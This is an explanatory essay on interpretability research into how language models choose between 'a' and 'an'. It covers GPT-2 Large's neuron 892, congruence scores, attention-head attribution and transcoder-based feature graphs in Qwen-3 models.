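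Here n is a neuron and t is a token. The first bracket is the neuron's lead over every other neuron for that token, and the second is the token's lead over every other token for that neuron. Multiplying them lowers the score of a pair in which only one lead is large. With invented numbers, leads of 10 and 0.1 give a score of 1, while two leads of 2 give a score of 4. The " though" neuron has a large first lead but a small second one, because its value for " however" is nearly as high.

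The best pair in GPT-2 Large was neuron 4142 in layer 33 and the token "i", with no space in front. The pile-10k passages on which the neuron fired most strongly confirmed the match, and the curves for all of the top five pairs rose clearly. Another of the five was neuron 4549 in layer 34 and the token "an", also without a space. That token rarely begins a word, so neuron 4549 has little to do with articles. Neuron 892 and " an" are also each other's best match.

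This is encouraging, but five pairs from the very top of a list are weak evidence about the rest of a 50,000-token vocabulary. Miller and Neo say they don't know whether congruence measures the extent to which a neuron predicts a token. Attention heads or a group of less congruent neurons may contribute most to predicting a given token, and a later layer may cancel what the neuron writes. Their raw lists also contained strange tokens that had very high congruence with one neuron in the last layer and ranked near the top for many other neurons too. They tentatively attribute this to hubness, a tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few points to be close to many others. It seems unlikely that so many neurons exist to predict the same few odd tokens, so high congruence can result from geometry alone.

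### Dot product or cosine similarity

One reader asked why Miller and Neo used the dot product instead of cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors and so compares only their directions. The reader pointed out that the length of a neuron's output weights is partly arbitrary. If you double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, its activation doubles but each unit of activation has half the effect. The neuron's overall effect stays the same, but its congruence with every token is halved.

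Miller and Neo replied that cosine similarity could also mislead. If two neurons have output weights that point exactly along the vector for " an", both have a cosine similarity of 1, but the one with the longer output vector raises the logit of " an" more at the same activation. They conceded that the input weights matter and suggested a version of congruence that would be multiplied by the average squared input weight.

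The reader then qualified the objection. Training usually penalises large weights, and a neuron can do the same job with the smallest penalty when its input and output weights are equally long, so their lengths aren't completely free. Also, scaling the input up and the output down by the same factor leaves the result exactly unchanged only for neurons with a simpler activation function than GPT-2's GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At z = 0.5 a neuron fires at 0.35, but doubling the input and halving the result gives 0.42. At z = 3 the two values are 2.996 and 3.000. So the objection is somewhat weaker for weak firing, but hardly weaker for the strong firing that goes with " an".

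The best measure depends on the comparison. The length of a neuron's weights can't affect how tokens rank for that neuron, so the objection doesn't undermine the finding that " an" ranks first for neuron 892. But length matters a great deal when comparing many neurons on one token, as Miller and Neo do when they claim that neuron 892 stands far above all the others, and in the first bracket of their score. Another reader pointed out that a neuron with lower congruence can still add more to a token's logit if it activates more strongly. Cosine similarity wouldn't fix that, because it also ignores activation. Comparing the neurons' contributions requires multiplying activation by congruence, measured on real text.

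Cosine similarity would be a better check than the dot product on the claim that the neuron basically adds the vector for " an". A long output vector can have a large dot product with that vector even when most of it points elsewhere, perhaps towards something a later layer uses. The patching experiment depends on neither measure, because it used the neuron's real activation and measured the change in the model's real output.

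### How unusual the neuron is

GPT-2 has many neurons that promote particular tokens, though few are linked as closely to one word as the "an" neuron. Gurnee and colleagues compared existing copies of small and medium GPT-2 that had been trained from different random weights. They looked for "universal" neurons, meaning those with a counterpart in the other copies that fires on the same text. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one medium model passed their threshold, which they admit has no principled basis. In the later layers, nearly all of the universal neurons affect the scores of a recognisable set of tokens.

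To classify neurons, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the vectors for all tokens to get its congruence with each one. A neuron that promotes a few tokens has values near zero for most tokens and very high values for a few, while a neuron that suppresses a few tokens has very low values for those instead. Other neurons split the tokens into two groups, for example by raising those that begin with a space and lowering the rest. Neuron 892 has a handful of high outliers, so it looks like a promoting neuron. Its position also fits, since promoting neurons become more common from about the middle of the model until near the end. The survey didn't include GPT-2 Large, so it is unknown whether a retrained copy would develop its own " an" neuron.

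Most of what a model does is harder to assign to single neurons. In the task studied in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, the ten most important neurons in the layer together only roughly separated the years after the start date from the earlier ones, and adding more neurons sharpened the cut-off. Other layers divided the work in the same way. Most neurons are also hard to describe individually. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to write short explanations of 307,000 GPT-2 neurons. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in firing for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%, though GPT-4 itself may have caused some of the failures.

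Results like these led many researchers to give up on neurons and instead train auxiliary models that extract sparse features. Another response is to change the model itself. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights held at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. These models are easier to understand but less capable.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) renewed the case for studying individual neurons. They argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons by using the output of the whole MLP, which is the sum of all the activations, each multiplied by its output weights. The individual numbers in that sum have no special meaning. When Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, they needed about a hundredth as many units to account for the same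 behaviour.

In their main test, which resembles the choice between "a" and "an", Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a singular or plural verb, as in "The parents are". They measured the difference between the logits of the two forms, estimated how much each neuron contributed to it, kept the neurons that contributed most and set the rest to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the difference, and setting those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. With a better method of estimating contributions, neurons did about as well as sparse features.

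The figures of 200 neurons and one neuron measure different things. The 200 together account for nearly all of the effect, and they include neurons that detect earlier in the sentence whether the subject is plural. Neuron 892 accounts for half of the effect on one prompt, and it acts only near the end, after other components have identified the fruit.

Arora and colleagues also found single neurons with a large effect. They asked a chat-tuned version of Llama 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For most of the questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state by turning one neuron in layer 23 up or down. But they list as a limitation that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their method selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question, and they picked out 23 of these that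 had especially meaningful descriptions.

Researchers don't yet know how much of a model's behaviour depends on small groups of neurons. Shilov and colleagues searched for such groups in Llama without choosing the tasks beforehand. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons could stand in for the rest of the MLP neurons in at least one layer, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. They stress that 10.3% is what their search found and isn't an upper limit.

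Grammar made up only 2.9% of the groups that Shilov and colleagues classified in that search, but those groups covered 15.3% of the prompts that any classified group explained. The researchers speculate that it is worthwhile for a model to reserve neurons for tasks that come up constantly and need an exact answer. Choosing "an" is such a task, which might be why GPT-2 Large has a neuron for it. But they didn't test the idea, and their method also finds common behaviours most easily.

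## What switches the neuron on

Neuron 892 fires only when earlier parts of GPT-2 Large activate it, but Miller and Neo's main experiments did not identify which parts do so. When a reader asked about this after publication, they replied that they had briefly investigated it by measuring how closely the residual stream after each layer aligns with the neuron's input weights.

### A push that builds up over many layers

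To produce its activation a, the neuron takes the dot product of the rescaled residual stream x with its input weights, adds a fixed number b (the bias) and applies GELU:

$$a = \text{GELU}\big(w_{\text{in}} \cdot \text{norm}(x) + b\big)$$

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so apart from the rescaling, the dot product is the sum of one contribution from each layer. Miller and Neo plotted the running total and each layer's contribution, presumably for the apple prompt. The total doesn't start to rise until layer 16, and no layer stands out as the main source. This is partly why they didn't investigate further.

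This is compatible with the patching result, in which attention in layer 26 had a clear effect. The patching score depends only on what differs between the apple and lemon prompts, while the dot product also includes what they share, such as signs that an article comes next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bias is −7, that seven layers each contribute 1 on both prompts, and that layer 26 contributes 1 on the apple prompt and 0 on the lemon prompt. The neuron's input is then 1 on the apple prompt and 0 on the lemon prompt, so its activations are 0.84 and 0. On a plot for the apple prompt, layer 26 would look the same as the other seven layers, even though it accounts for the whole difference in activation between the two prompts.

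Layer 26 could also affect the neuron indirectly. Its attention heads might write information about the fruit in a direction orthogonal to the neuron's input weights, and the MLPs in layers 27 to 30 might convert it into a direction that aligns with those weights. Miller and Neo's plot would then show no contribution from layer 26, even if the neuron would not activate without that layer.

### Amplifying a signal for "an"

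The running total also jumps after layer 31, the neuron's own layer, which is too late to have switched the neuron on. Miller and Neo think the neuron's own output to the stream causes almost all of this jump. That output raises the total a lot if the neuron's input and output weights point in similar directions. They found that the input weights have a high dot product with the vector for " an", though not as high as the output weights do. So they suggested that the neuron is at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron, which fires when the stream already points towards " an" and then adds more of " an".

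If the input weights pointed exactly along the vector for " an", the neuron's input would track the score " an" already had. The neuron would fire whenever earlier layers had raised that score far enough, so the choice of " an" would begin in those layers.

This is compatible with the logit lens plot, where the logit difference moved towards " a" until layer 31. If the earlier layers raise the scores of both articles, but " a" more than " an", the difference falls even while the score of " an" rises.

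Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, call neurons of this kind enrichment neurons. An enrichment neuron's input and output weights point in similar directions, so it adds more of what it detects. For example, one in a late layer of the model OLMo-7B promotes "review" when the residual stream already points towards "review". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that such late neurons reinforce predictions the model has already formed.

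Their evidence doesn't transfer directly to neuron 892. The 12 models they studied have gated neurons, which compare the stream with two sets of input weights instead of one. In the last few layers of those models, the typical neuron instead tended to remove some of what it detects. They also picked their examples for being easy to interpret.

Neuron 892 may do more than boost an existing " an" score. In the smaller GPT-2 models that *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* covers, the cosine similarity between a neuron's input and output weights is at most about 0.8. Even at 0.8, the component of the input weights perpendicular to the output weights is 0.6 times the input weights' full length. If the same limit holds for GPT-2 Large, neuron 892 could also respond to something besides the current score of " an", such as a sign that the fruit's name starts with a vowel.

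A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small seems to boost " to" in much the same way. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu et al., 2024) compares its input weights with the output weights of earlier components and finds many that feed it. One of these, neuron 1321 in layer 7, seems to respond to words that often come before "to", such as "bring" and "relating". Setting that neuron's output to zero lowered the logit of " to" after "In relation" but not after "I was listening".

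Two prompts are weak evidence, but they illustrate how the words just before a token can make the model favor it, without the model anticipating any later word. Neuron 892 might be activated partly in this way too, for instance after "half", which often comes before "an hour".

### The whole word or only its vowel

Miller and Neo took the layer 26 result to mean that the model represents "apple" at " picked", which they considered obviously necessary for predicting " an". But "apple" is already in the prompt, three words before "picked", and an attention head can copy information about it from there. To choose the article, the model needs only the fact that the word starts with a vowel sound. The head could copy the whole word or just this fact.

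GPT-2 Large may well encode the first letter of "apple" at that word's position. *Universal Neurons* describes "alphabet neurons" in the smaller GPT-2 models, each of which fires most strongly on a single letter and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. The paper reports them for 18 of the 26 letters, and they belong to a family of neurons found mostly in the first two layers. If GPT-2 Large has them too, an attention head in layer 26 could copy the information that the word begins with "a" without copying the word itself.

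Kim and Lee have since shown that in newer models the first sound alone can change the article, even when the noun is already in the prompt. They had models translate a Chinese sentence containing an invented noun, and they changed only the part of the noun's vector that marks it as starting with a vowel or a consonant. The models' preference shifted between " a" and " an" accordingly. But a model that copied the whole invented noun, including its sound, would behave the same way.

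The neuron's activation also can't show whether a head passes on the upcoming word or only its first sound. Neuron 892 takes a single dot product of the residual stream with its input weights, so it responds only to the part of a head's output that lines up with those weights. Each head in GPT-2 Large passes on 64 numbers, which can hold much other information. One head could carry the word "apple" and another only its opening vowel, and both could raise the neuron's activation by the same amount.

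An experimenter could look for that other information by taking the output of layer 26's attention at " picked" from a prompt about an orange tree and putting it into the apple run. Both fruits start with a vowel, so the article should stay " an" whether the heads carry the word or only its vowel. But a plural can also follow "picked", so the experimenter could check whether the swap makes " oranges" more likely relative to " apples" at that position. If it does, the heads carry information about which fruit it is. If it doesn't, but a swap with "lemon" still makes " a" more likely, they probably carry little more than the first sound. Having the model continue the text to see which fruit it names would be a poor test, because after writing " an" it can attend to the name of the tree again.

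Other prompts could test whether the neuron responds to the noun in the prompt or to the word that will follow the article. Suppose the first sentence ended with "picked a ripe pear". The pattern would then call for "a ripe apple", so the right article would be " a", although "apple" would still be in the prompt. If neuron 892 fired as strongly as on the original prompt, it would be responding to the sound of "apple" and not to the word after the article. The comparison would be fair in that both prompts contain "picked a", giving the model the same article to copy.

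Changing the prompt to use a eucalyptus tree, with leaves instead of fruit, would help to separate sound from spelling. "Eucalyptus" begins with a vowel letter but takes "a" because its first sound is a "y". If layer 26 pushed the model towards " an" for this prompt, its attention heads would seem to be copying the first letter.

The strictest test is to leave the noun out, as Hanna and Ameisen did in the accountant prompt, so that attention cannot copy the noun's vowel sound. Miller and Neo report no such prompt for GPT-2 Large.

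### Which attention heads feed such neurons

Neo and colleagues studied many "next-token neurons" to find out which attention heads make them fire, and in what contexts. A next-token neuron's output weights line up with one token's vector, so the neuron promotes that token when it fires.

Researchers calculated each GPT-2 Large neuron's highest congruence with any token. The neurons that best match tokens are mostly in late layers, so they chose the 40 with the highest values from each of the last five layers, 200 in all. To see what makes these neurons fire, they ran 10,000 prompts from The Pile through the model and, for each neuron, kept the 20 prompts that activated it most strongly. They then cut as much as they could from the start of each prompt while keeping at least 80% of the neuron's activation. For example, a news article about a new baseball stadium in Oakland shrank to "while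 baseball stadiums can come and", where the next word is "go".

Next they calculated how hard each head pushes the neuron on a given prompt. Their head attribution score is the dot product of the head's output o with the neuron's input weights:

$$A_{h,n} = o_h \cdot w_{\text{in},n}$$

Heads in later layers get a score of zero because they can't affect the neuron. Much like Miller and Neo's plot, the score breaks down contributions to the neuron's activation, but by head instead of by layer. A neuron in layer 31 can receive input from 640 heads. Neo and colleagues count a head as active on a prompt if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

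This threshold is relative, so an active head isn't necessarily important. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 15 of the 640 heads would pass the threshold on every prompt, even when MLPs contributed most of the neuron's activation. The score also misses heads that affect the neuron indirectly through an intermediate MLP, as heads in layer 26 might for neuron 892.

An example is a neuron for the word "as". One attention head is active on "will be available as early as" and "would reach as high as", but inactive on "other kinds of work, such as" and "whatever he wants so long as". The neuron fires in all four contexts, but this head helps activate it only in the first two.

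Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 explain the difference, and its explanation was based on meaning, citing approximate times, ranges and comparisons of speed or level. A simpler explanation fits these four examples equally well. The head might just be picking up the first "as", since both active examples contain an earlier "as" and neither inactive one does. If so, the case resembles the apple prompt, where attention can also get the relevant information from a word already in the text.

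The neuron for "number" is in layer 31, like neuron 892. One attention head helps activate it in rankings such as "peaked at number one", and another does so in phrases such as "passport number". If Neo and colleagues numbered the heads in order from the first layer, these two heads are in layers 25 and 27, and a head that helps activate the layer 31 neuron for "only" is in layer 26. So heads in this part of the model seem to act directly on next-token neurons in layer 31, which makes a direct link from layer 26 to neuron 892 more plausible.

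### How well GPT-4 could explain the heads

To explain many attention heads, Neo and colleagues selected those active on between 25% and 75% of a neuron's prompts. For each head, they showed GPT-4 the prompts on which it was active and those on which it was inactive, and asked GPT-4 to explain the difference. They then gave GPT-4 10 new prompts and had it predict, from the explanation alone, whether the head would be active on each.

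The mean score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, where random guessing would give about 0.5. Changing the number of example prompts shown to GPT-4 made little difference, with means of 0.571 for 10 prompts and 0.565 for 30. The scores were still higher than those for randomly chosen neurons in the same layers, by a statistically significant margin. A few explanations are very good, but the explanation for a typical head predicts its activity only slightly better than chance.

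Even this small margin is hard to interpret. Neo and colleagues describe the score as the average of the true positive and true negative rates, but their printed formula averages the share of GPT-4's "active" answers that were right and the share of its "inactive" answers that were right. If GPT-4 gives only one kind of answer, the score is the share of those answers that were right. So if the neuron is active on 7 of the 10 prompts, an explanation so vague that GPT-4 always answers "active" scores 0.7.

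Some of the low scores are probably due to GPT-4's poor explanations. Neo and colleagues found heads that are active only when a phrase repeats and the neuron's token is about to follow it again. GPT-4 missed this pattern and gave very broad explanations or pointed to the length of the prompts. The apple prompt also repeats phrases ("I climbed up the" and "tree and picked" both occur twice), so GPT-4 might explain the heads that matter there poorly too.

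### Removing the heads

Neo and colleagues also tested whether the heads affect the model's predictions. They set one head's output to zero at a time and measured how much the probability of the neuron's token fell. It fell more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it was inactive. The p-value for this difference was 2.09 × 10⁻²³ for GPT-2 Large, 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ for GPT-2 Medium and 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ for GPT-2 Small.

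These p-values make chance a very unlikely explanation, but the falls were small compared with the original probabilities. Neo and colleagues suggest that similar heads may be active in the same contexts, or that backup heads may take over when one is removed.

The ablations also don't show that the heads work through the neurons. Setting a head to zero removes all of its effects, including any direct effect on the logits. This is a particular problem for a neuron that boosts an existing signal. If its input weights line up with the token it promotes, as neuron 892's partly do, a head that writes in that token's direction both activates the neuron and raises the token's logit directly. Separating the two effects would require removing the head's output from the neuron's input while leaving it in place for the rest of the model.

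Neo and colleagues cite the " an" neuron but report no heads, explanations or ablations for it, though it may be among the 40 neurons they chose from layer 31. Most of their published examples are for words such as "only", "together" and "number", which are often predictable from the preceding phrase. The heads that feed the " an" neuron may work differently, because the right article depends on a word that comes after it. Running GPT-2 Large once on the apple prompt and once on the lemon prompt would be enough to calculate the head attribution scores for neuron 892. Comparing the scores would show whether any of the 20 heads in layer 26 contribute directly to the neuron's activation, and how much of that contribution depends on the fruit.

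## Tracing the choice through sparse features in Qwen-3

Neo and colleagues' head attribution score measures only the direct effect of an attention head on a neuron. It leaves out routes that pass through an MLP, and it doesn't trace the effect back to the words of the prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of attribution to a whole model. For a given prompt, its method produces a feature graph, a diagram of how the input tokens affect the model's internal features and how those features affect each other and the scores of the possible next tokens. Hanna and Ameisen used these graphs to find out what happens in Qwen-3 between "financial records" and " an".

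### Why researchers moved from neurons to sparse features

Neuron 892 is unusual because it promotes one word. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a diagram of neurons hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues give superposition as one likely reason neurons respond this way. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

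Suppose, for example, that a model has only two numbers to represent "fruit", "money" and "weather". It can give them three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only "money" is present, the dot product with the money direction is 1, and the dot product with each of the other two is about −0.5, which a later component can treat as zero. The model can therefore distinguish the three concepts, even though neither number stands for any one of them. The second number, for example, rises with "money" and falls with "weather". This works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If "fruit" and "money" are both present, the dot product with each of their directions is 0.5 instead of 1.

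Neurons are also often slightly active. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the software library used to make the Qwen-3 graphs, points out that this makes it hard to say when a neuron is really firing. A sparse feature is exactly zero on most text, so there is less doubt about when it is on.

Ameisen and colleagues prefer to build graphs from sparse features because the results are easier to interpret, but they say the method also works with ordinary neurons and can still give useful results. Arora and colleagues' later success with neurons in Llama is consistent with this.

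### Detecting "an" and predicting it

A feature can relate to "an" without helping to choose it. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features found in language models, lists one in the last layer of GPT-2 Small (layer 11) that fires on the word "an" itself. Six of the ten tokens it promotes most are words that can follow the article: " optional", " alternative", " assortment", " overview", " independent" and " orderly". The other four, such as "alyses" and "abolic", complete a longer word that starts with " an", like " analyses" or " anabolic". The ten tokens it lowers most all begin with a consonant, and several are plurals, such as " birds" and " jokes", which couldn't follow "an" anyway.

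So this feature fires after the model has chosen the article, like the six Llama neurons that Shilov and colleagues found. Neuron 892 fires one token earlier and promotes " an" itself. A label such as "the word 'an'" could describe either. Telling them apart requires checking both where each one fires and which tokens it promotes.

According to an automatic label on the same entry, the feature responds to both "an" and "a". That is unlikely to be true in general, because the feature is active on only 0.185% of tokens. In Miller and Neo's sample of The Pile, " an" alone made up about 0.12% of the text. The two figures may come from different kinds of text, but "a" is so much more common than "an" that a feature firing on most instances of both would be active far more often.

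### How a transcoder imitates an MLP

Hanna and Ameisen obtained their features from transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary model that imitates one MLP. It takes the MLP's input h and tries to reproduce its output y, by way of a long list of numbers z that are mostly zero:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in z is the activation of one feature. Each row of the encoder matrix holds one feature's input weights, which determine what makes the feature fire. The function f ensures that activations are never negative. In the Qwen-3 transcoders, f is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each column of the decoder matrix holds one feature's output weights. The transcoder computes the imitation ŷ by multiplying each column by its feature's activation, summing the results, and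 adding a constant vector.

A feature therefore works much like a neuron. The dot product of its output weights with a token's output vector measures how strongly the feature directly promotes that token, as Miller and Neo's congruence does for a neuron.

The features become sparse through training. The language model itself stays unchanged while the transcoder processes up to billions of tokens and adjusts its own weights to reduce two things at once:

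$$\lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert$$

The left-hand term is the error in the imitation, and the right-hand term penalises activity in the features, with λ setting the balance. Because of this penalty, the transcoder does best if a few features account for most of what the MLP does on any given token. It also needs many features to be available. The Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 in each layer, 32 times the number of values in the 14-billion-parameter model's residual stream.

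To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the passages where it fires most strongly and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses, then label it. Labeling depends on judgment, and Hanna and colleagues say that how best to evaluate the labels is an open question.

Transcoders also imitate MLPs imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with a more elaborate kind of transcoder, in which each feature can write to every later layer. On prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, their largest version matched the original's top prediction only about half the time. Transcoders that imitate one layer each, the kind used for Qwen-3, did worse.

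### Building a feature graph

The method compensates for these errors by adding a correction to each transcoder's output, equal to the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's. With these corrections, the substitute model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. But nobody can say what a correction represents. Hanna and colleagues warn that if much of the influence in a graph starts from these error terms, the graph may be missing important mechanisms.

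The researchers also hold two things fixed at the values they had when the model processed the prompt. One is the attention pattern, meaning how much each head attends to each earlier token. The other is the divisor in each rescaling of the residual stream, such as the σ that appeared in the formula for neuron 892's effect on a logit. Nothing nonlinear then remains between one feature's output and a later feature's input. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product:

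$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here a is the source's activation and w is the connection's weight, summed over all routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature. These include routes where an attention head copies information from an earlier token. Neo and colleagues' attribution score is the same sort of quantity, with a head as the source and a neuron as the target.

The direct effects on a feature add up to its total input, apart from a constant. As an invented example, suppose a feature promoting " an" receives input from an "accountant" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.5, a feature for job descriptions with activation 2 and weight 0.25, and an error term that contributes −0.4. These effects add up to (3 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.25) − 0.4 = 1.6, and most of that comes from the accountant feature.

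The researchers trace the choice backwards from the output. They first subtract the average of all the token vectors from the vector for " an", so that a feature that raises every token's score equally counts as having no effect. One backward pass through the model then gives the direct effect of every earlier feature, error term and input token on the logit of " an". They repeat this for the features that matter most, to find what activated them, until they reach the words of the prompt. The earliest methods switched off each feature in turn and reran the model each time. Later methods were faster but less accurate.

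Hanna and Ameisen traced back from at most 7,500 features per prompt, which took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion parameters. For display, they kept only the features that accounted for 80% of the total influence.

Researchers then group similar features by hand. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt includes the word "Digital" and the model has to write an acronym. Three features responded to "digital" in different spellings and contexts, but only the "D" mattered for the acronym and all three affected the same later features, so the researchers merged them into a single node. They also tried to automate such groupings, but no method worked for everything they wanted to show.

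### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention head selects which earlier tokens to attend to and copies information from them. A feature graph includes the copying but takes the selection as given. The graph for the accountant prompt can show that information about "financial records" reached " is", but not why a head attended to those words.

Some words may therefore look less important than they are. In Ameisen and colleagues' example, which used an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affects what the attention heads attend to. "Someone who" in the accountant prompt might work the same way, for instance by directing attention to the description of the job.

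Freezing the divisor, σ, also leaves out effects that work by changing it. Gurnee and colleagues found a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 that made the model less certain by increasing σ, and this neuron would seem to do very little in a graph like this. The omission matters little here, because the final σ can't reverse the choice between two articles.

The substitute model may also arrive at its answer differently from the original, even though the two agree by construction on the prompt being studied. When the interpretability company Goodfire applied the method to GPT-2's greater-than task, the graphs recovered much interesting structure but also differed from the earlier account based on neurons and heads. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* cites this as a hint that sparse features may break a computation down differently than earlier work did. Researchers therefore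 treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

### 458 descriptions that never name the noun

Miller and Neo's apple prompt already contained the noun. Hanna and Ameisen removed that shortcut by describing the noun without naming it. Their test set has 108 professions (86 take "a" and 22 take "an") and 350 concrete nouns (267 take "a" and 83 take "an"). Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the descriptions, and the researchers checked them by hand and rewrote any that were too vague.

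Given only a description, the models often didn't continue with an article, so Hanna and Ameisen put a completed example, chosen at random from the same set, before each description. One prompt starts with a description of a person who treats physical or mental conditions, ending in "is a therapist", and the model must then continue "Someone who heals sick pets is".

The completed item also gives the model an article to copy. About 77% of the items in the set need "a", so the completed item usually contains "a". A model that only copied the article would do well on the "a" items and badly on the "an" items. Success on the "an" items is therefore more impressive, but some failures could come from copying and not from a missing noun. Comparing prompts by the article in their completed item would separate these two causes, but Hanna and Ameisen report a single result for each model and article.

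The scoring also assumes one particular noun. If a model predicts "bookkeeper" where the test set has "accountant", " a" is the right article for its noun but counts as an error. Checking the descriptions by hand should have removed many such cases, though probably not all.

### Only the larger models reliably say "an"

Hanna and Ameisen traced features in five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They also measured recall for each article, which is the share of items needing that article where it is the model's top prediction.

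All five models have a recall above 0.8 on the "a" items, which a model can achieve by always saying "a". The two smallest do exactly that, so their recall on the "an" items is zero. Recall on "an" rises smoothly through the 4B and 8B models and passes 0.8 only at 14B. Like the 14B model, a 32B model succeeds consistently, but it had no transcoders, so only its behaviour could be tested.

A recall of 0.8 is a convenient marker more than a real boundary. With 105 "an" items, it means 84 correct answers, and the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. The smooth rise also suggests that the ability grows gradually with model size and doesn't appear suddenly at 14 billion parameters.

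When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the right article in the behavioural test, the models generally produced the expected noun more than 60% of the time. Being given "an" makes the noun easier to guess, since it rules out every word that starts with a consonant sound. Even so, the smaller models often seem able to find the noun once the article is in place, but they don't seem to use it one token earlier to choose the article.

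The same pattern appears in the verb task. The small models could do the subtraction but used the wrong verb, writing things like "there are 1 dog".

All of these models had learned to predict text and then been trained to follow instructions. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base models, which had only the first stage of training. The base models did slightly better. Their recall on "a" was similar, and their recall on "an" was higher at every size from 1.7 billion parameters up. So the ability to choose "an" comes from next-token training, and the later training seems to have weakened it a little.

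On the verb task, the order was reversed, and only the instruction-trained models became good at choosing "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data. Sentences with articles resemble the text base models train on, while instruction training heavily emphasizes mathematics. Their explanation is plausible, since the base models also got the number right after the wrong verb, but nobody has tested it by changing the training data.

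### From "financial records" to " an"

For the accountant graph, Hanna and Ameisen used the prompt "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is", and the 14B model's top prediction was " an". They labelled the main groups of features, which form a chain.

The chain starts with the words "financial records". Information from these words reaches the article position, " is", where it activates features for "accountant". These are noun features, sparse features that represent the upcoming noun before the model writes the article. Their top-activating passages are about accountants and accounting.

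The accountant features then activate features that promote the word itself, which Hanna and Ameisen label *say "acc"*. The model is therefore already representing the word it is likely to write after the article, and slightly raising that word's score. The articles still score higher at this position, so the model doesn't write the ungrammatical "is accountant".

The next features in the graph raise the logit of " an". They play the same role near the end of the computation as neuron 892 does in GPT-2 Large. Miller and Neo's experiment left open what promotes " an" when the noun isn't in the prompt. In this graph, it is at least partly a representation of "accountant", as the noun-first account predicts.

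The article features are labeled *say "a/an"*, which covers both articles, but a feature that raised both equally couldn't help with the choice. The noun features activate the specific article features that promote the right article. The graph could also fit a simpler arrangement, in which the accountant features raise " an" directly and other features signal only that some article is due. Hanna and Ameisen ran a separate intervention to test this possibility.

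The graph doesn't show whether the model has memorised the article for each noun or relies on a shared property such as "starts with a vowel sound". Hanna and Ameisen describe no feature for such a property in the chain, but the connection between two features can include it even if it has no node of its own.

The noun features that are active before "an accountant" also fire on the word "accountant" in ordinary text, so they don't seem to be specific to planning. The model reuses its normal representation of a word before the word appears.

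Graphs for two other languages suggest that the representation has more to do with meaning than with grammar. In a Spanish version of the task, the model had to choose between "el" and "la" based on the gender of the coming noun. The noun features fired on the English word, which has no grammatical gender, so something else in the model would have to supply the gender. The models were also worse at this task, and their recall on "la" never passed 0.6.

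In Chinese, a number usually needs a measure word before the noun, like "loaves" in "two loaves of bread". Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences in which the measure word depends on a noun that comes later. The graphs contained features for the coming noun, such as "bird" or "painting", and for measure words in general, but often none for the particular measure word the model chose. The transcoders may have missed such features, in which case their effect would be hidden in the error terms. So the chain in the accountant graph, with a feature for every step, doesn't appear in every task.

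It is also only one example, which the researchers call typical after examining some of the graphs by hand. To cover the rest of the test set, they needed a rule a computer could apply.

### The rule for picking out noun features

Hanna and Ameisen count a feature as a noun feature if it is active at the article position and meets either of two conditions. The feature must promote the expected noun or the beginning of that noun, as the *say "acc"* features do, or the noun must appear in at least five of the ten passages on which the feature fires most strongly. They report that this rule selects much the same features as their search by hand.

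The rule can miss a noun that the model represents. If the description leads the model to represent "auditor" but the test set's answer is "accountant", a feature for "auditor" won't count. Hanna and Ameisen found no features for the expected noun on some items, and think the models don't always represent that exact word.

It might also occasionally include too much, because the paper sets no minimum length for the beginning of a noun. For a word such as "anchor", " an" is a possible beginning, so a feature that only promotes the article could pass as a noun feature. This would affect few words, but they would all be words that take "an", and the most important results are for those words.

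### How much influence passes through them

After identifying the noun features, Hanna and Ameisen calculated the share of influence in each graph that passes through at least one of them. They added up the influence along all routes from the prompt to the logits, including those with several steps.

On the "an" items, this share tended to be larger when the model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly, as expected if the noun helps the model override its default of "a". On the "a" items, the difference was smaller and reversed, even though about as many noun features were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the noun features aren't generally helpful there, presumably because the model would say "a" without them.

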